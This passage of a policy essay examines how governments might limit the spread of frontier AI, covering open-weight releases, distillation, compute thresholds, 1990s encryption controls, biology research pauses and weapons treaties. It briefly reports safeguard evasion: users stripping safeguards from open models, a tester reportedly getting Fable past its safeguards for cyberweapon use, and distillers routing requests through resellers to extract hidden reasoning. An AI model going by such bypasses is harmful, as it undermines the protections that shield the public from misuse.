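The US government can do little to stop companies and researchers from publishing AI research. Export rules exempt published information, and to block a publication, the government would have to convince a court that the publication posed an imminent threat to national security. No federal agency has clear authority to classify AI research that a company funded itself. Competition has restricted publication more than the law has. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training method secret and gave competition as one of its reasons.

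### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model gives other countries the finished product, on average about four months after closed models reach the same level. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, described it as by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes up half a byte, a common compressed format, the whole model needs

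2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

Storing Kimi K3 would take 18 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and running it would take a few more for working memory. A university could afford those chips, although it could never afford to train such a model. Controls strict enough to prevent training may therefore do almost nothing to prevent use.

People who want to restrict open-weight releases point out that users can remove a model's safeguards, and that the developer can't monitor those users or withdraw the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* adds that independent testers found it far easier to trick Chinese models than American ones into ignoring their safeguards.

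But an American ban would remove few of the best open models, because most of them are Chinese. The strength of the best open model depends on whichever capable laboratory is most willing to publish, so this is another case of the unilateralist's curse. The US government could instead forbid American companies to use Chinese models, but the models would remain available everywhere else. This would also disrupt American businesses, because prominent American developers build products on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

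Some analysts want more American releases instead. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting AI companies cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking competition law if they publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. This is plausible for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

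The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule shows how foreign releases can undermine a national control. It limited chip exports and required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted published parameters and closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open model, even a Chinese one, would have reduced what the rule covered.

A new rule might also face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thought it unclear whether parameters are speech, but still recommended building speech protections into any licensing system. An article in Lawfare argues that parameters are not speech, because they only instruct a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other.

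Chinese companies may restrict their own releases before any government does. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba published the parameters of a leading Qwen model in July 2025 but offered Qwen3-Max that September and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 2026 only as services. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI have continued to publish leading models, so the change is limited to Alibaba. Its motive is probably money, since a company that hopes to sell access to a model has less reason to give it away.

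### Distillation

Developers can also learn from a closed model through distillation, in which they question a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" model to imitate its answers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. They published the work in November 2024, two months after o1 was first released.

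A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly. This matters most to developers who are short of chips, so distillation partly offsets the export controls.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had collected 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to a newsletter in Lawfare. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a heavy user could easily reach, so volume alone would not identify such accounts as fraudulent.

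On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the agencies matched companies to the models they had allegedly used. Z.AI, for example, had allegedly taken billions of word fragments from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies hid their requests by sending them through resellers that removed identifying details, and switched to another route when a provider blocked one. They used some requests to extract reasoning that the provider keeps hidden.

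The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of the data it had obtained through distillation. They said only that the Chinese state was probably aware of the campaigns.

China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere used, including American ones. It also threatened to retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry instead credited China's progress to self-reliance.

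The Commerce Ministry has a point about distillation. The technique is legal, and Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. But the American complaint also concerns fraudulent accounts and broken contracts, which a general defence of distillation does not cover. According to NDTV, Chinese officials had said in talks in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they promised nothing specific.

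It is still unclear how much of China's progress in AI comes from distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. scaling01 found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, but reasons other than distillation could explain this: it is easier to follow than to lead, and developers may have tuned their models to well-known tests.

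Kimi K3 shows why the size of the effect is hard to judge. The agencies said that Moonshot had used significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train the model. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, but Anthropic had to withdraw it for more than half of that time, which left Moonshot about 18 days of normal access. Fable's answers therefore probably affected only the last stages of training, which can matter a great deal but could hardly account for the whole model. Only the Chinese companies could measure the effect, by training the same model with and without answers from American models.

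How followers learn from the leader affects how long an American slowdown could last. In Gan's model, about 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader. American companies could slow their rivals considerably by protecting their models better if most of that learning is distillation, but only a little if most of it comes from published methods and from seeing what is possible.

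Governments have few good ways to stop distillation. The US agencies advised companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. The government could also punish companies that distill with sanctions or trade restrictions, but these would come after the student model had learned from the answers.

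### Researchers who change country

AI researchers know much that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed or how to rescue an unstable training run. They take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2025, for example, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, to lead its work on AI models. A new employee can share years of experience almost immediately, though only in areas where they have worked.

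The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference and found that 47% of the top researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, compared with 42% in the United States. In 2019, 11% worked in China and 59% in the United States. China has gained from researchers who stayed as well as those who returned. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad.

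The US government can prosecute people who take documents. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres to benefit China. Stopping people from using what they remember is much harder. The chip rule of October 2022 required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip factories, but the United States has no equally broad rule for people who train AI models.

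Export law can also restrict foreign researchers inside the United States. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that showing them controlled technology counts as an export to their home country. He warns that applying this rule to AI models could lock out the people needed to fix them and make it harder to recruit from abroad. If those researchers then went home, the rule would spread the knowledge it was meant to contain.

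### Why compute thresholds wear out

Better methods also weaken any rule that identifies dangerous models by how much compute their training took. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor r each year, the amount needed after t years is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ r^t

With a threefold yearly fall, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured the rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. This makes a large difference to how long a threshold lasts:

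| Halving time | Yearly fall | Compute after two years, starting from 10^26 | Time until it drops to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.25 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |

The true uncertainty is wider, because the estimate concerns how well models predict text, and its data end in 2023. Some newer comparisons suggest that the compute needed for a given performance is falling faster. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 used about an eighth of the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier, and scored about the same. But the US agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 partly on American models' answers. The compute used to produce such answers does not count towards the total for the model trained on them, so this method, called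 distillation, can keep a model under a compute threshold that it would otherwise exceed.

Like DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a capable model below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, used 5.8 × 10^24 operations and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. The original GPT-4 scored 126, although it used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold.

A government could lower the compute threshold every year, but it would then have to supervise more and more developers. It could instead keep the threshold fixed, which makes sense if it wants to examine the newest models for unknown dangers, because those models usually take the most compute to train. A fixed threshold works much less well for a known danger, because a model that can help people make a weapon is no safer if it took less compute to train.

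### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The closest precedent for controlling AI models is the US attempt to control encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s, the government listed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. They could usually get one only for products with short keys, typically 40 bits.

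Netscape sold Americans a version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption keys, which nobody could break by trying every value. It gave most foreign users a version with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key in eight days with ordinary workstations.

The controls did not stop the software from spreading. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon reached other countries over the internet. According to Corgea, a security company, he spent three years under criminal investigation. Prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charges. Because the rules did not cover printed books, supporters later published PGP's source code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into computers.

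Three Americans challenged the controls in court. Philip Karn had permission to export a book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code on it, and a judge upheld that distinction in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing system violated free speech, but it withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor, a different appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The Supreme Court did not rule on any of the three cases.

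Meanwhile, foreign companies sold encryption products that American companies could not export. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and at least 167 of those products used strong methods. In January 2000, the US government let companies export products with keys of any length to most customers after a single review. Foreign competition, lobbying by American companies and the lawsuits had all put pressure on the government to do this, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

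From the government's point of view, the controls partly worked. Most people used American browsers, so the rules kept ordinary foreign users on weak encryption for years, even though any expert could get stronger encryption. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys and that attackers could force a connection to use them.

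Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI either. The encryption precedent supports their argument for open-weight models, which people can copy as easily as PGP, but it fits closed frontier models less well. One programmer with a personal computer could write strong encryption, so foreign products were soon as good as American ones. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and foreign developers have so far remained months behind.

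### A closed model withdrawn

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that classified tests determine which models the system covers. A company can then give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model before sharing it with trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

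On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

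The legal basis was also doubtful. Users of a closed model receive its answers, but its parameters stay on the company's servers. Rozenshtein thought the government plausibly had the authority but noted that export law had not traditionally covered foreign access to software running in the United States. An essay in the Harvard Law Review treated the export rules as a strained fit. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it.

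On 26 June, the government let selected organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls four days later, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

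OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. Emil Michael, vice chair of the president's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. By October, the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

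Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order cut off foreign partners who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign customers might decide not to depend on American AI. If those customers turned to open Chinese models, no American order could reach them.

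Even so, the US government had removed a leading model from worldwide use within hours, without asking any other country. It could do this because the developer was in the United States and had not released the model's parameters. China has the same power over its own companies until they release a model's parameters. But the American order restricted who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic from developing the next ones.

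Such control lasts only until someone elsewhere publishes an equally capable model. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, an earlier version, to selected partners in April 2026. In July, scaling01 estimated that the leading Chinese laboratories would match it about nine months after that release, with a range of roughly seven to 12 months.

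## Restraint agreed among biologists and their governments

Biologists have several times held back research in many countries at once without a binding treaty or an order like the one that withdrew Anthropic's models. Usually the scientists agreed to stop, and governments wrote rules later.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacterium might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics,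 as well as experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

They also asked for an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). The roughly 150 participants decided that most of the work could resume, with safeguards matched to the estimated danger. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and advised against a few experiments altogether.

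National rules then replaced the agreement. In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines for the researchers it funded. Britain set up an advisory group to review experiments, and other European countries mostly copied one of the two systems. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dated the US moratorium to 1974–1976 and knew of no other suspension of biomedical research in the country before 2012.

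No violation of the pause has come to light. However, Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the later rules in 1980, when he treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. Going abroad did not protect him, because his laboratory still depended on grants from NIH, which withdrew some of them.

The pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those relied on public money, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded in April 1976. The scientists also expected to resume soon. But their agreement covered only open research. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use the same methods.

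### Sixty days that lasted a year

The 2012 pause began after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. On 20 December 2011, the US government asked two journals to publish the teams' main conclusions without the details, as Nature's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported.

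A month later, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders and colleagues from China and Japan, signed *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012). According to the terms quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, they agreed that for 60 days they would do no research that led to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with live viruses that had already spread between ferrets.

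The signatories wanted to give governments time to settle the safety conditions, but governments took longer than 60 days and reached different answers. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, October 2012) reported that Dutch advisers considered the existing laboratory conditions adequate, while Canada's public health agency required the highest level of containment. The researchers declared the pause over in January 2013. By then, according to *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues), some countries had met the pause's aims and others were close. Scientists in countries that had not yet decided, including the United States, were supposed to keep waiting.

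None of the signatories is known to have broken the agreement. They included the people doing the work, so they could keep the promise themselves, and many probably hoped that a voluntary stop would prevent a stricter compulsory one. The existing results were still published. The US government's advisers changed their minds about publication in March 2012, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The dispute continued after the pause ended, and the US government stopped funding such work from 2014 to 2017 and restricted it again in 2025.

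### Cloning a person

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Britain, Japan, France and many other countries then banned reproductive cloning, which means cloning to produce a child. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001.

Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but negotiators could not agree on therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo for its stem cells without starting a pregnancy. The United States and many predominantly Catholic countries wanted to forbid both. *UN committee approves declaration on human cloning* (Mayor, 2005) described three years of failure to reach a more binding agreement. On 8 March 2005, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration calling on members to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity. The vote was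 84 in favour and 34 against, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent (UN News, *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning*, 2005), so only 44% of the membership supported the declaration.

Britain, France, Norway, Japan, China and South Korea voted against the UN declaration on human cloning. John Reid, the British health secretary, said it would make no difference to stem cell research there, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. Supporters of a total ban had therefore given up a near-unanimous agreement on reproductive cloning for a divided vote on a broader declaration.

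The United States never passed a federal law against reproductive cloning, yet there is still no proof that anyone has cloned a person. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never offered evidence. The bans may be only part of the reason, because cloning is inefficient and few people want it. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two surviving infants. A doctor who tried this with women would cause many miscarriages, and couples who want a child usually have better options.

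### Editing embryos

Changing the genes of an embryo is technically easier than cloning, and people who want it have a stronger medical reason. Scientists call it heritable editing because a child born from the embryo can pass the changes on to descendants. Scientists at an international meeting agreed in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to use the method in a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly approved.

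In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had stopped him. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China had only guidelines against such experiments in 2018, but later made conducting them a crime. In 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but the health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. Punishment may deter scientists who want a career, but the Chinese authorities learned of the births only when He announced them.

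Many countries had already forbidden heritable genome editing. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant laws, guidelines or treaty obligations. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, 75 of the 106 prohibited heritable editing, 70 outright and five with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. The centre is a watchdog group critical of the practice, and two of its staff worked on the survey. The other 31 countries surveyed had no prohibition, and the survey did not cover almost 90 more. In 2024, South Africa issued research ethics guidelines that appeared to allow heritable editing, though its health law seems to forbid it.

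Governments wrote many of these bans before anyone could edit an embryo precisely, so they gave up very little. van Beers (2020) noted in *Rewriting the human genome, rewriting human rights law?* that people began to question such bans once the CRISPR editing tool made the practice feasible. Scientists also object less strongly to embryo editing than they did to cloning. Most say "not yet" instead of "never", and *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), a report by a commission of national academies, set out what a country should have in place before it allowed a first use.

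Investors have become interested in embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American startups that were considering it in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that a couple who carry a risk of inherited bowel cancer have invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos for research.

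None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy. US law bars the FDA from considering such an experiment, and Tie hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company will publish its safety results before it considers trials. But Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that cites The Wall Street Journal and The Independent, reports that Preventive has raised $30 million and considered doing early research in a country with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. R. Alta Charo, a legal scholar at the University of Wisconsin, told NPR she feared "genome-editing tourism". The clinics on Roatán suggest her fear is realistic, because a fertility clinic needs only one willing country and customers who can pay.

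### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a company, which builds it from a sequence they send. The company can check the sequence against those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and verify the customer's identity. Many biosecurity specialists regard synthesis as the best place to apply controls in biotechnology, because a design on a computer can do no physical harm until somebody makes the molecule.

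DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Suppliers adopted screening software and formed consortia, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, explain that the main consortium wanted shared standards partly to stop customers refused by one company from trying others.

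Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). The share of orders that get checked is higher, because the largest companies generally screen. But screening may offer less protection than these figures suggest. In a test with a fictitious customer, almost all the suppliers approached, including most of the consortium members among them, filled orders that they should have questioned.

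Screening DNA orders costs money, causes delays and sometimes means turning away a sale. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, calls the present arrangement "an honor system" and points out that a company that skips the checks may win the order. Careful companies therefore want a law requiring screening. In June 2026, American DNA makers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

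On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that a federal agency has tested, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The machines must run only jobs that approved software has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

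Privately funded buyers are exempt. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate of 25% for their share of US research on human pathogens. Bills in Congress would cover the whole market. California enacted a law in September 2026 that forbids unscreened sales in the state and sets penalties of up to $5,000 a day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). But the law requires suppliers to follow the 2024 federal framework, and the White House replaced that framework five weeks later, so suppliers may have to satisfy two standards.

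Rules elsewhere are at different stages. The EU has proposed binding rules with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt them in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms. Britain has voluntary guidance and is considering a law. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* notes that a British law would achieve little unless the other main centres of DNA synthesis also act. China has no national requirement, but BGI and Tsingke, two of its largest suppliers, have joined the consortium and say they screen.

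Mehta and Hopkins argue that a law covering the American market would spread screening without diplomacy. American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them, so the law might reduce the risk from about half of all orders. This approach relies on the Brussels effect and has the same weakness, because a supplier could screen only its American orders. Covering half the orders would also reduce the danger by less than half, since a would-be attacker would look for a supplier that does not screen.

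In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) say they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. That would still leave up to 140 of the 700 suppliers not screening, so they also want attackers to be unable to identify those suppliers. They warn that advances in DNA assembly and AI could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and they are starting work on other chokepoints, such as contract laboratories.

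### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things use almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, so immune systems might not recognise it and predators might not be able to eat it.

No mirror organism exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should create one, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning. Several had previously regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal but changed their minds while studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They thought it was at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026) estimates ten to 30 years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*.

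Scientists are unusually united against creating mirror life. The synthetic biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone agrees" it would be a very bad idea, as quoted in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Scientists disagree about how far the research should go. Individual mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so a ban on all mirror chemistry would set back medicine. But some of the same chemistry would bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell.

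The restraint would also have to last much longer than the pauses of 1974 and 2012. Suppose that ten groups become able to make a mirror bacterium and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. That chance would fall to about 10% if each group's yearly chance were 0.1%.

Strategists at RAND, an American research organisation, therefore want action before the first mirror organism exists. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports that they recommend the United States start with China, and warn that an agreement limited to allies could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent. They also advise openness, because the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work. Biologists have made a good start, but their promise is untested because nobody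 has yet been able to break it.

### Whether ageing research and AI could do the same

In both the 1974 and 2012 pauses, few groups could do the work, most of the leading ones agreed to stop, they lost little money by stopping, and funders or journals could punish anyone who continued. Two cases are a small sample, and these conditions may have made a breach pointless as much as they prevented one. But restraint has been weaker where these conditions are missing, as in DNA synthesis.

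| Research | Groups able to do it | Agreement to hold back | Money lost by holding back | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few | Strong | Little | Public funders |
| Bird flu transmission, 2012 | Few | Strong for a short pause | Little | Funders, journals |
| Reproductive cloning | Few | Very strong | Little | Courts in many countries |
| Heritable editing | Many | Strong for now | Growing | Courts in many countries |
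| Unscreened DNA sales | Hundreds of suppliers | Strong among large firms | Some lost sales | California, and US funders from 2027 |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Strong | Little so far | Public funders |
| Ageing research | Many | None | Large | Funders, for academics only |
| Frontier AI | Few | Divided | Very large | Governments |

Ageing research has almost none of these features. Many universities can do it, and most scientists in the field think that slowing ageing would do good. Agreement is more likely on a narrower restraint, such as not selling unproven treatments, but stem cell medicine is a discouraging precedent. The main professional society for stem cell research has condemned such sales since 2008, but clinics that get their income from customers don't need journals to publish their results. Leigh Turner found that the number of American clinics selling unproven stem cell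 treatments rose from 570 in 2016 to more than 2,700 in 2021.

Frontier AI resembles the biology of 1974 in that only a few companies can do the most advanced work, but the other conditions are much less favourable. The open letter of 2023 proposed a pause of fixed length on a defined kind of work, much as the flu researchers did, but the leading laboratories had not written it and none of them stopped. They had far more to lose than Berg or Fouchier, and any that stopped would have lost customers to rivals. The heads of AI companies did agree publicly on a binding safety rule in the letter on DNA screening, but the burden of that rule fell on another industry.

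Journals have little influence over AI companies, which can keep their methods secret and still sell the results. The closest equivalent to NIH is probably the small group of firms that own the chips, because a laboratory that lost access to the chips would have to stop training models. But three of those firms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have invested billions of dollars in the laboratories they would have to cut off.

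## What nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties achieved

The scientists who paused their work in 1974 had no power over Soviet weapons laboratories. A treaty binds the governments that join it, and it may also let inspectors check what they do. Nearly every government has joined the three main treaties on weapons of mass destruction, with 191 members in the nuclear treaty, 193 in the chemical treaty and 190 in the biological treaty. But the nuclear treaty requires inspections only of members without nuclear weapons, the chemical treaty requires them of all members, and the biological treaty has no inspectors. Comparing the three therefore gives a rough idea of what inspection adds.

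### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but its scientists expected other countries to build them within years. Advisers to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspecting national nuclear plants would not prevent this. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. The advisers proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants. A country that built such a plant itself would then be breaking the rules, whatever it intended, and the others would have time to react before it had a bomb.

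The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations that June, after adding a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy them first. In December, a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

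The plan would probably have failed even if it had been better drafted, because Stalin's bomb programme was already under way. Countries still disagree about what should come first, because those that are ahead want controls before they give up their lead, and those that are behind don't want controls that keep them there.

### Counting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required much less. It recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

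Members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check the declaration much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot track nuclear material by weighing alone, so they also seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

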